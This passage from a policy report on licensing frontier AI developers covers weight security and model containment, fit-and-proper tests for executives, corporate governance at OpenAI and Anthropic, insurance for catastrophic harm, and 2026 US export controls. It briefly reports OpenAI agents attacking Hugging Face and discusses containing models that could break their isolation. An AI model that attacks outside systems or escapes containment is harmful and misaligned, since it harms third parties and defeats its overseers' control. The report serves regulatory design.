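The FRONTIER Act would cover some of this. A developer would have to report a loss of control even if it occurred before release, and the commerce secretary's emergency orders could extend to internal use. But such an order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and the harm reported at Hugging Face was far below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed to add containment language to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER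 Act*).

### How much security a model needs

The right level of security depends on what a thief could do with the model. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, SL3 for one that could substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for one that could automate it. If a license copied this scheme, the security required of each developer would depend on its evaluation results, much as it would under capability tiers.

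Those results would often arrive too late. A thief can take the weights as soon as they exist, which may be before testers have finished. Secure buildings and specialized chips also take years to plan. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. An agency that waited for a dangerous test result before requiring such work would leave the model poorly protected in the meantime. The agency would instead have to set the required security level from a forecast, based on tests of earlier models and the computing power the developer planned to use.

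The agency could require the same minimum security level from every license holder and enforce it without evaluating any model. RAND suggests that developers might apply security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed. SL3 would be a reasonable minimum, since frontier developers may already be close to it and even a model whose danger is uncertain is worth protecting from criminals.

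A uniform requirement is harder to defend at SL4 and SL5, where RAND's experts disagreed most about whether the benefits justified the loss of productivity. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an online essay, argues that SL3 suited the models of its time, but that SL5 would be needed to be sure of safety. It adds that even a cautious company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would pressure it to move faster. A federal license would ease that pressure from American rivals but would not bind foreign ones. Developers would still ask for evidence that their models were dangerous enough to justify the expense, and much of that evidence would come from evaluations.

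Containment depends more directly on evaluations, because the model is the attacker. Isolation that holds a weak model may fail against one that can discover new software flaws. Inspectors can check that monitors are running and that staff respond to alerts, but they need to know how well the model can attack the isolation to judge whether it is strong enough.

The security condition would in effect ban open-weight frontier models if the statute made no exception for publication, because a developer cannot publish its weights and keep them secret. RAND excludes published models from its study because protecting individual copies is pointless once anyone can download the model. An open-weight developer could still guard the weights until publication and contain the model during training and testing. The license could then require the developer to get the agency's permission to publish. The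 agency would need evaluations to judge how dangerous the model was, and would grant or refuse permission on that basis.

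## Fit-and-proper tests and corporate governance

OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face. A licensing agency could ask in advance which manager is responsible for piecing such warnings together, and whether that person is fit for the job. Financial regulators already ask this about the people who run banks.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, senior British bankers avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. A parliamentary commission answered in 2013 that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". In 2016 Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks, and it later extended the regime to insurers and most other financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers,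 describes it in *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). It works in four steps:

1. The firm divides up responsibility. The chief executive, the heads of finance and operations, and the chairs of the board and its main committees each hold a "senior management function". The firm must also assign certain duties to named managers, such as making sure that its whistleblowing system works. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and a map shows how the statements fit together.
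2. The firm vets the candidate. It must satisfy itself that the person is fit and proper before it applies for approval, according to Saunders' *Will I pass the Fit and Proper test?*, a law firm's guide. It looks at qualifications, training and competence, and contacts previous employers.
3. The PRA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or both decide whether to approve the candidate.
4. Once in the job, the manager must take reasonable steps to carry out those responsibilities. If something goes wrong, the regulator knows whom to ask about it.

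The FCA's *Assessing fitness and propriety* (2024) explains that, at the third step, the regulator weighs the candidate's honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. Competence means having the training and experience for the particular job. Financial soundness concerns the candidate's own finances, such as a bankruptcy or unpaid court debts, not the firm's capital.

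The FCA's *FIT 2.1 Honesty, integrity and reputation* lists 16 kinds of evidence for the first test. They include criminal convictions, adverse findings in civil cases, dismissal from a position of trust, and involvement with a company that lost its license. The FCA also considers whether the person has been truthful with regulators. It decides case by case, so a conviction does not automatically disqualify anyone. But the list is open-ended, and some entries, such as having been the subject of an investigation, count before anyone has proved wrongdoing.

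The law gives the regulators three months to make these decisions, but in their latest reported quarters the FCA decided 94.7 percent of applications within two months and the PRA decided 98 percent.

The British government wants to halve the burden that its Senior Managers & Certification Regime places on firms. Under the plan in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), firms could fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. The government would also repeal the statutory rule that firms certify less senior staff as fit and proper every year. Some firms said this rule required thousands of assessments, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. These changes need legislation, which the government has included in a financial services bill, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). An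 AI license could avoid this burden by applying its fit-and-proper test only to the few people who make the important decisions.

### Does the regime change conduct?

The PRA's 2020 evaluation drew on interviews, regulatory data, a survey of its own supervisors, and a survey of senior managers and a sample of 140 firms. About 95 percent of the firms said the regime had a positive effect on individual behavior, and 94 percent of the senior managers reported positive changes. The respondents were answering their own regulator, however, which may have made their answers more favorable. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, asks whether the optimism is premature and counts 120 surveyed firms, less than 10 percent of some 1,500 financial institutions.

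The PRA found less evidence that firms had changed what they did. It could not tell whether the regime had led firms to cut managers' pay more often or more deeply after failures, and firms made limited use of the notices for reporting misconduct to regulators.

Other studies also found mixed results. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions. The managers described a real change in attitudes toward risk, but Mondaq notes less evidence of change among other staff. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) describes interviews in which some people reported more careful decisions and clearer records, while others saw managers calling in lawyers and avoiding risk to protect themselves.

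Australia introduced a similar regime for bank executives. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023) studied it in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, using a survey and 41 interviews across 15 organizations. They found that the regime made executives feel more accountable and manage risks more diligently.

Regulators may not need to punish many people to get this effect. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025) concludes that the lack of enforcement in Britain seems to matter little, except for the signal it sends.

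Most of this evidence comes from managers describing themselves or their firms. It moderately supports the idea that people take more care when a failure can be traced to them. An AI regulator can learn much less from it about whether vetting keeps out bad candidates, because nobody can observe how the rejected candidates would have behaved in the job.

### Bank charters and broadcast licenses

American bank regulators also vet managers, but as part of a wider assessment of the company. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is the Treasury bureau that charters national banks. Under its regulations, the office considers whether the organizers know banking law, whether the directors and managers have relevant ability and experience, and whether the bank has enough capital for its business plan. It also considers whether the bank can reasonably be expected to become profitable and whether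 it will operate safely. Organizers, directors and senior executives submit personal and financial histories for a background check.

Federal law also covers people who buy control of a bank later. A buyer must notify the regulator before acquiring 25 percent of the votes, and often before acquiring 10 percent. The regulator can block the purchase because of the buyer's finances, competence, experience or integrity.

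The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a narrower test of character. The Communications Act requires applicants for a broadcast license to give facts about their "character", a broad term. In 1986 the FCC decided to focus on whether an applicant would be truthful and obey its rules, based on past violations of those rules and lies to the commission. It would also consider misconduct outside broadcasting, but mainly when a court or agency had already established it, such as fraud against the government. In 1990 it expanded the policy to cover all felony convictions.

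The case of RKO General shows how much honesty with the regulator can matter. In 1980 the FCC refused to renew the company's license for a Boston television station, citing several kinds of misconduct. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal the next year solely because RKO had not been candid with the commission. It had withheld information about an investigation of its parent company.

Candor would matter even more in AI licensing, because an agency would depend on developers to report break-ins, alarming test results and models that escape their limits, much of which no outsider would otherwise see. A proven lie to an evaluator or regulator is also a sounder basis for refusing a license than an impression that an executive is reckless.

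### Named officers at an AI developer

An AI license could follow the British system by requiring each developer to assign a few duties to named people. The table shows one way to divide them.

| Duty | Likely holder | What the agency could check |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the license conditions as a whole | Chief executive | Whether safety and security teams got the staff and time they asked for |
| Contain models during training and testing | Head of research | Whether monitors covered every evaluation |
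| Protect the weights | Head of security | Who had access, and how quickly staff investigated alerts |
| Evaluate models and advise on release | Chief safety officer | Whether the officer saw all the results before the decision |
| Report incidents | Head of compliance | When staff discovered each incident and when they reported it |
| Supervise the executives | Chair of the board's safety committee | What the committee asked, and what it did about the answers |

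The agency could do these checks with records and interviews alone, but it would need evaluation results to judge whether an officer's decision to release a model was reasonable.

Competence would be hard to judge because there is no established qualification for running a frontier laboratory. If the agency looked for experience, it would favor people who had already worked at a leading developer. The PRA heard a similar concern, that firms might propose candidates who resembled past ones to win approval more easily. An AI agency could accept experience from fields such as nuclear safety or computer security, particularly for officers whose job is to challenge the researchers.

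A license should require vetting of anyone who can appoint a developer's directors or overrule its managers, as well as its officers, because the officers may not have the final say. Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. British regulators already have a category for senior managers at a parent company, and the American rules on buying control of a bank could cover investors who gain control later.

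A chief safety officer's power depends on who can overrule or dismiss that person. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, an internal safety group makes recommendations but cannot block a release. The company's leaders decide, and a board committee can overturn their decision. A license could require the safety officer's signature for any release and let only the board overrule a refusal, with written reasons sent to the agency. It could also require the company to tell the agency why it dismissed a safety officer, because otherwise a chief executive who disliked a refusal could replace the officer with someone more agreeable.

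### OpenAI's board crisis

In November 2023, OpenAI already had a board with the power to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a commercial company, and its directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. On November 17 they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless he returned. Five days after his dismissal, OpenAI announced an agreement to bring him back with a mostly new board.

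OpenAI's old board had the legal authority to remove Altman, but it could not use it without risking the collapse of the company. An agency with the power to approve executives might have strengthened the board's position, because Altman could not have returned as chief executive without the agency's consent. But the agency would have faced the same threat. If Microsoft had already held a license, OpenAI's employees could have moved there and continued their work.

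The agency would also have had to decide what Altman's dismissal proved. Under the FCA's list, dismissal from a position of trust is relevant but not decisive. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, but concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Without the full evidence, a regulator would have to choose between the old board's judgment and that summary.

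OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, which may pursue a public mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, who must consider only the mission on safety matters. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model.

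OpenAI accepted these terms to avoid a legal challenge from the states, so they resemble license conditions. They give the safety committee a clear power to stop a release, but the committee would still face the pressure that defeated the board in 2023, from employees and investors who stood to lose a great deal of money.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

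Anthropic had unusual governance when it made the change. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the company's directors. Such a board can protect a company's mission from shareholders, but the directors may themselves decide that a promise no longer serves the mission. They might think that, if rivals would continue anyway, a pause would only let less careful companies take the lead.

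A fit-and-proper test would not have prevented Anthropic from changing its voluntary pledge. The company published the new policy, and openly changing a voluntary promise is not dishonest. If the pledge had been a license condition, Anthropic would have had to ask the licensing agency to change it. To decide, the agency would have needed to know how dangerous the models were and whether the safeguards were adequate, so it would have relied on evaluations.

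### The National AI Charter Act

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed making governance a much larger part of a license. Under the framework described in her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (October 1, 2026), every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States. The framework follows bank charters in requiring constant oversight and the separation of certain businesses, and follows the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons in requiring testing before release. A company that refused or broke the terms would have to shut down.

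The framework is a plan for a bill and not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes its main governance terms:

- A company would need reapproval of its charter every ten years.
- Its board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.
- An independent chief safety officer would report to the board.
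- Executives would sign safety and compliance certifications every quarter, under penalty of perjury.
- A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both.

These terms mostly concern how a company is organized, whereas the British test also covers managers' past conduct. The three new directors could demand information and raise objections, but on a board of nine the other six could outvote them. Reporting to the board would give the chief safety officer some protection from the chief executive but would not by itself let the officer stop a release.

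The certifications would work best for specific facts about what the company did. Perjury requires a person to state something they do not believe. An executive who swears that monitors ran on every evaluation, knowing that they did not, has committed a crime that a prosecutor could prove. If the executive swears instead that a model is safe, that is an opinion, and the prosecutor would have to show that the executive did not hold it.

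As Broadband Breakfast notes, the framework does not define "AI company" or explain how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. A hospital that adapts a model to summarize patient records might or might not need a charter. Amazon sells cloud computing and develops its own models, so it would apparently have to give up one of the two businesses, but the framework doesn't specify which assets that would include.

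The Jayapal bill would combine corporate governance requirements with direct federal oversight of AI systems. High-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release. The government would also run adversarial stress tests and control a kill switch, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*.

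In *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), an article for The Capitol Forum's newsletter, Jayapal writes that the charter would ban models that could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or facilitate crime. Enforcing that ban would require testing models. The provision on crime would also need a threshold, because any model that writes convincing emails could help with fraud.

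### Political favoritism

A government that can refuse a license because of an applicant's character can use that power against its critics. In 1972 President Nixon, angry about the *Washington Post*'s coverage of Watergate, told aides that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" when its television licenses came up for renewal. People with ties to Nixon soon challenged the licenses of the paper's two Florida stations. The challenges failed, but the company spent time and money defending itself. An AI developer that opposed a president's policies could face the same treatment.

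Narrow, published grounds for refusal would make the character test harder to abuse. Congress could limit the test to established facts, such as a court's finding of fraud, a proven lie to a regulator or a serious breach of an earlier license. The test should exclude reputation and unfinished investigations, both of which British regulators may consider. If unfinished investigations counted, a hostile government could open one and then cite it as a reason for refusal. The nuclear licensing statute, which also mentions an applicant's "character", gives an agency more discretion than an AI regulator should have.

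A narrow test would miss some people who are unfit to run a frontier developer. An executive who had repeatedly misled a board, but never a court or regulator, would pass. Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal from OpenAI would not have counted, whatever the full evidence showed. This gap is probably acceptable, since the named duties and reporting rules would still apply to anyone who passed, and the agency could act on a lie told after the license was granted.

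Publishing the grounds for refusal also does not stop an agency from searching one company's history more thoroughly than another's. Congress could require the same checks for every applicant and written reasons for every refusal, but much of the protection against unequal scrutiny would have to come from limits on the agency's discretion.

Jayapal's framework has a more serious weakness here, because legislators can vote against a company for any reason. According to Broadband Breakfast, a new federal authority would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, while Congress would have to approve larger ones. Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States for twenty years in 1816, and the charter's renewal became a central issue in the 1832 presidential election after Andrew Jackson vetoed it. State legislatures also used to charter banks one at a time, often as political favors,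 until states such as New York began granting charters to any applicant that met published conditions.

An agency has chartered national banks since the 1860s. Jayapal cites those charters as her model, but her framework would bring back votes on individual companies for the largest developers, which can also afford the most lobbyists.

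## Financial assurance

When regulators charter a bank, they check its capital as well as its founders' honesty. An AI license could likewise require a developer to carry insurance, set aside funds or post a bond. With a bond, a third party, usually an insurer, promises to pay the government if the developer fails to meet an obligation, and can then recover the money from the developer.

### Three aims

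Financial assurance can show that a company has the money to operate safely. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, regulators worried that a plant's owner might be unable to pay for a cleanup. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners must now carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to pay for stabilizing and decontaminating it. A frontier developer that ran out of money might lay off its security staff while its model weights were still worth stealing. A license could require a bond to pay for a year of security and an orderly shutdown. An accountant could estimate the size of the bond from the developer's budget, without testing a model.

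Financial assurance can also guarantee payment to victims. This matters most when a company is "judgment-proof", meaning that it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it but that smaller developers might not. One of those smaller developers, Anthropic, has since grown. Trout put its annualized revenue at about $2 billion, and an op-ed in Common Dreams reports that it is now preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. But a developer's valuation could collapse after a disaster, when victims would need the money.

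Finally, an insurer can reward caution by charging careful companies less. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an insurer also has reasons to make its customers safer, since it keeps the savings from any accident they avoid. But insurance can also make a company less careful because somebody else pays for its mistakes, which economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring and conditions outweigh this effect.

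Financial assurance works well only if the developer is legally responsible for the harm. A liability insurer pays what its customer owes, so a developer that owes nothing has little reason to buy cover. Weil and Arnold (2025) make this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a California report that had suggested insurance might be enough without liability.

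### How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a system with two main layers for paying people harmed by a nuclear accident. As of July 2025, the owner of each plant buys $500 million of private insurance for the site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. Each reactor owes an equal share (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

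If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, the plant's insurer would pay the first $500 million, and the operators of the 95 reactors in the pool would split the remaining $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. At the maximum charge, this second layer would raise about $15 billion. A further 5 percent surcharge would bring the total, including the plant's own insurance, to just over $16 billion.

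If the coverage required by the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents runs out, Congress has promised only to decide whether more relief is needed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a similar structure for AI, describes the government as a third layer of insurance, but the Act does not guarantee victims any government money. The coverage has never come close to running out. The Three Mile Island accident cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

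Price-Anderson is designed mainly to pay victims. Its second layer does little to reward individual caution, because a careful operator owes as much as a careless one, but it gives every operator a financial interest in the others' safety.

An article in Lawfare proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Frontier developers would be jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company could pay, which would give each a reason to watch its rivals. But the pool would have far fewer contributors, so to raise $15 billion from five developers, the government would have to charge each $3 billion, about 19 times the maximum charge for a reactor.

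### How the government sets insurance for rocket launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates a "maximum probable loss" for each commercial space launch and requires the launch company to insure up to that amount. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines this as the largest loss reasonably likely to result from the launch. For harm to outsiders, the FAA ignores losses with a probability below one in ten million.

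Suppose there is a one-in-eight-million chance that launch debris kills or injures 30 people. That probability is above the cutoff, so the company would have to insure against the accident. At the FAA's figure of $3 million per casualty, it would need $90 million of cover, plus an amount for property damage. An advisory committee report published by the FAA recommends raising the cutoff to one in a million. This accident would then no longer count, and the company would need less insurance for an equally dangerous launch.

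The law also caps the requirement. For harm to outsiders, the cap is $500 million or the most insurance the world market offers at a reasonable cost, whichever is less. For damage to government property, the cap is fixed at $100 million, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Instead of buying insurance, a company can show in some other way that it has the money. The FAA's *Financial Responsibility* adds that everyone involved in a launch must promise not to sue the others, so the insurance mainly covers claims by outsiders.

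The insurance required of launch companies has been modest. *Commercial Space Launches*, a 2012 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the requirement averaged about $99 million per launch, although insurers were willing to cover up to $500 million. At the time, a federal program could cover about $2.7 billion beyond the required insurance.

### The launch method applied to AI

Suppose Alder, the fictional developer from the discussion of tiers, applies for a one-year license and the agency uses the launch method. The probabilities below are invented.

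| Harm to outsiders | Assumed chance in the year |
|---|---|
| At least $1 billion | 1 in 200 |
| At least $10 billion | 1 in 5,000 |
| At least $100 billion | 1 in 200,000 |

The agency then chooses a probability cutoff and requires cover for the largest of these losses that is at least that likely. The last column shows the required cover when it is capped at $2 billion.

| Cutoff | Required cover | With a $2 billion cap |
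|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | None | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 in 10 million, as for launches | $100 billion | $2 billion |

Without a cap, the choice of cutoff can change the required cover from nothing to $100 billion, even though Alder's models are the same in every row. The cutoff is a political decision about which disasters to ignore, so it cannot be determined by testing.

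The result is also sensitive to errors in the probabilities. If the cutoff is 1 in 10,000 and Alder persuades the agency that the chance of a $10 billion loss is 1 in 20,000 rather than 1 in 5,000, its required cover falls from $10 billion to $1 billion. Alder would therefore have good reason to hire experts to argue for a lower estimate.

A low cap removes most of these disputes. With the $2 billion cap, the agency would only need to know whether a $10 billion loss was more likely than the cutoff, not how much more likely. If Congress copied the launch rule and limited the requirement to what insurers offer at a reasonable cost, the market would probably set the amount, and the probabilities would hardly matter.

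### Where the probabilities would come from

The FAA can estimate the danger of a launch from the rocket's design, its planned path and the number of people underneath. An AI agency would have to combine much less certain numbers. For example, the 1-in-5,000 chance of a $10 billion loss might come from multiplying four estimates:

- a 10 percent chance that a capable group tries to use the model for a major attack that year
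- a 5 percent chance that the model can give the group the help it needs
- a 20 percent chance that the safeguards fail to stop it
- a 20 percent chance that the attack then does at least $10 billion of damage

Dangerous capability evaluations inform the second estimate, and tests of the safeguards inform the third. If an evaluation of a new model raises the second estimate from 5 to 50 percent, the overall chance rises to 1 in 500. With a cutoff of 1 in 1,000, Alder's required cover would then go from $1 billion to $10 billion. Neither kind of test can supply the other two estimates, so the agency would still have to guess at part of the risk even if the tests were perfect.

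Past losses would be a better basis if there were enough of them. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* finds that catastrophe bonds, which pay investors to take on the risk of an extreme loss, face the same lack of historical data as insurance. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes a federal database of AI incidents to fill the gap. That should help with common accidents such as software errors, but much less with disasters that have never happened.

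The agency could also ask experts. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure developers against the extreme risks that private companies won't cover, and charge fees based on a survey of experts, including the developers. The government could then set fees without officially testing each model. But the experts would presumably rely on test results to tell models apart, and the developers would know the most about those results.

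Insurers can set premiums without evaluations by using rough substitutes. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can price the technology risks of a particular AI company, but Trout reports that the two scholars still expect premiums to reflect facts such as the size of its business and the industries it serves. Trout replies that even crude prices would discourage developers from releasing products too fast. That may be right, but a premium based on size gives a developer no reason to make its model safer.

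The record of cyber insurance gives Trout's argument some support. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims for the year were only 32.4 percent of cyber premiums. Trout concedes that this is little evidence of whether insurers charged each customer the right price, and that exclusions for catastrophes kept losses down. From other cases, including the pandemic, he concludes that insurers price uncertain risks reasonably well if they have anticipated them, but very badly if they have not.

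### What insurers sold and excluded in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 several large insurers, including AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Berkley's wording would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy language for much of the industry, released optional exclusions for generative AI. One of these excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as harms such as defamation, according to the National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*.

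By contrast, cyber insurers began to cover AI explicitly, though often for small amounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of $5 million in cyber cover that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Most of these changes affect businesses that use AI rather than companies that train frontier models, but they show how wary of AI insurers are.

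Frontier developers already have general liability and cyber policies. Trout thinks these probably cover most small accidents, but is almost certain that they exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Specialist AI cover is much too small to fill the gap. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, reports that Munich Re sells up to $50 million of cover for model errors. The head of an AI insurer told the Journal that developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

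Insurers worry most about many claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not price a fault in one widely used model that led to thousands of claims at the same time.

Prices also show how little insurers know about catastrophic AI risk. Some told Trout they might cover a developer's catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars for 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. Ignoring expenses and profit, those premiums would fund a payout of the full limit every 10 to 17 years. An average nuclear site pays about $1.5 million a year for its $500 million of cover, or 0.3 percent of the limit, which would fund a full payout about every 330 years.

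Many insurers set the terms of AI insurance policies by running simulated tests of how often a system makes mistakes, according to the Hindustan Times. If a license required insurance, the agency might skip its own evaluation only because the insurer had already tested the model. The insurer would also choose the tests and might keep the results private. An agency that wanted to use the results would need a right to see them.

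### Mandatory insurance for frontier developers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants developers to pay for more of the risk they create. He suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that legislatures require liability insurance for training and deploying advanced AI. Developers would need this insurance before training a model, so insurers would have to judge the company's plans and its earlier models.

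Trout favors requiring only a few frontier developers to buy insurance. The policies would cover only certain catastrophes, with a limit of about $2 billion or more. Insurers would need a high rating for financial strength and could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or attacks with biological or chemical weapons.

He would also bar developers from using a "captive", an insurance company that covers only its own parent. Some of the largest technology companies already have one. A captive could technically satisfy a license condition while leaving the developer to judge its own risks. The ban therefore matters if the condition is meant to provide outside scrutiny, but a well-funded captive might be acceptable if the only purpose is to pay victims.

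Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse much more than $500 million of this cover, so developers might be unable to obtain a license that required $2 billion. He would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer they own together, as nuclear operators did. If they failed to cooperate, he would have the government make insurance companies provide the cover jointly. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members to examine their models, though the companies it was supposed to discipline would own it. Trout's employer insures AI and has an interest in such a requirement, although he says it did not fund the research.

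Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on the nuclear liability system to propose that, for catastrophes, a developer would be liable even if it had been careful, its liability would be capped, and victims could not sue anyone else. Trout warns that if developers were liable only for carelessness, they would owe damages only when they fell below normal industry practice, and an insurer that covered the whole industry could save money by keeping that practice undemanding.

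### A flat sum

Congress could avoid estimating probabilities by requiring the same amount from every license holder, say $2 billion. The agency would only have to check that the policy or fund was real and that the developer could not withdraw the money. The Price-Anderson Act works much like this for large reactors, setting the first layer of coverage at the most that private insurers offer on reasonable terms, however dangerous the particular plant is.

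A $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year at the quoted rates of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. For Alder, that is 3 to 5 percent of the about $4 billion it spends on AI each year. The real price might be higher, since the quotes were for much smaller policies. A developer could instead put $2 billion of its own money into a protected fund, which would avoid moral hazard but favor rich applicants.

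A flat sum is a workable way to guarantee victims some payment, and the agency could enforce it without evaluations. It does much less to reward caution. Developers who use their own funds must set aside the same amount whether they are careful or careless. An insurer can charge careless developers more, but only if it can tell them apart from careful ones.

### Catastrophes that no fund could cover

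The Common Dreams op-ed supports a federal license with insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms". But it also argues that insurance and bonds assume money can make up for the harm afterwards, and that it can't after an existential catastrophe. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says some smaller disasters, such as one that killed a million people, would also be impossible to pay for. At the FAA's $3 million per casualty, that would cost $3 trillion, while all US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion.

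Trout replies that partial cover can still help. An insurer with $2 billion at stake would want strong security and monitoring, and measures that prevent a $2 billion disaster should prevent some larger ones too. This is plausible for theft or a cyberattack, where the same controls protect against smaller and larger disasters. But the insurer loses the same $2 billion whether the damage is $2 billion or $2 trillion, so it has no financial reason to pay for a precaution that prevents only the larger disaster. Trout thinks this matters little, because he doubts that liability above a certain amount would lead companies to take many more precautions.

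Weil would instead let courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. Developers would then have a reason to prevent disasters too large for anyone to sue over, provided that smaller accidents of the same kind came first. The court would have to decide how much worse the accident could have been, which depends on what the model could do.

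## Federal control of model releases in 2026 without a licensing statute

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration restricted access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although Congress had not given any agency the power to license frontier AI. Critics called this a de facto licensing system. The White House replied that developers did not need its permission to release a model.

### The executive order of June 2

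In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, and the White House began preparing an order on AI and cybersecurity. An early draft would have given the government access to certain models for up to 90 days before their public release, according to Mondaq (2026). The signing was expected on May 21, but the administration delayed it while officials debated how much oversight was appropriate. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the period to 30 days.

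*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

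The order relies on the president's general powers and does not cite a statute that authorizes control over AI models. Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from citing section 3 as authority for licensing, but it does not ban licensing under other laws, and section 5 preserves any powers agencies have under those laws. Section 5 also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer could not use the order to challenge the classification of its model.

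### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a model for the general public, and the related Mythos 5. On June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, as quoted in News Times (2026), required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before it exported either model or gave access to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

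Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department often sends such letters to restrict semiconductor sales to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

The letter cited two legal grounds: a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

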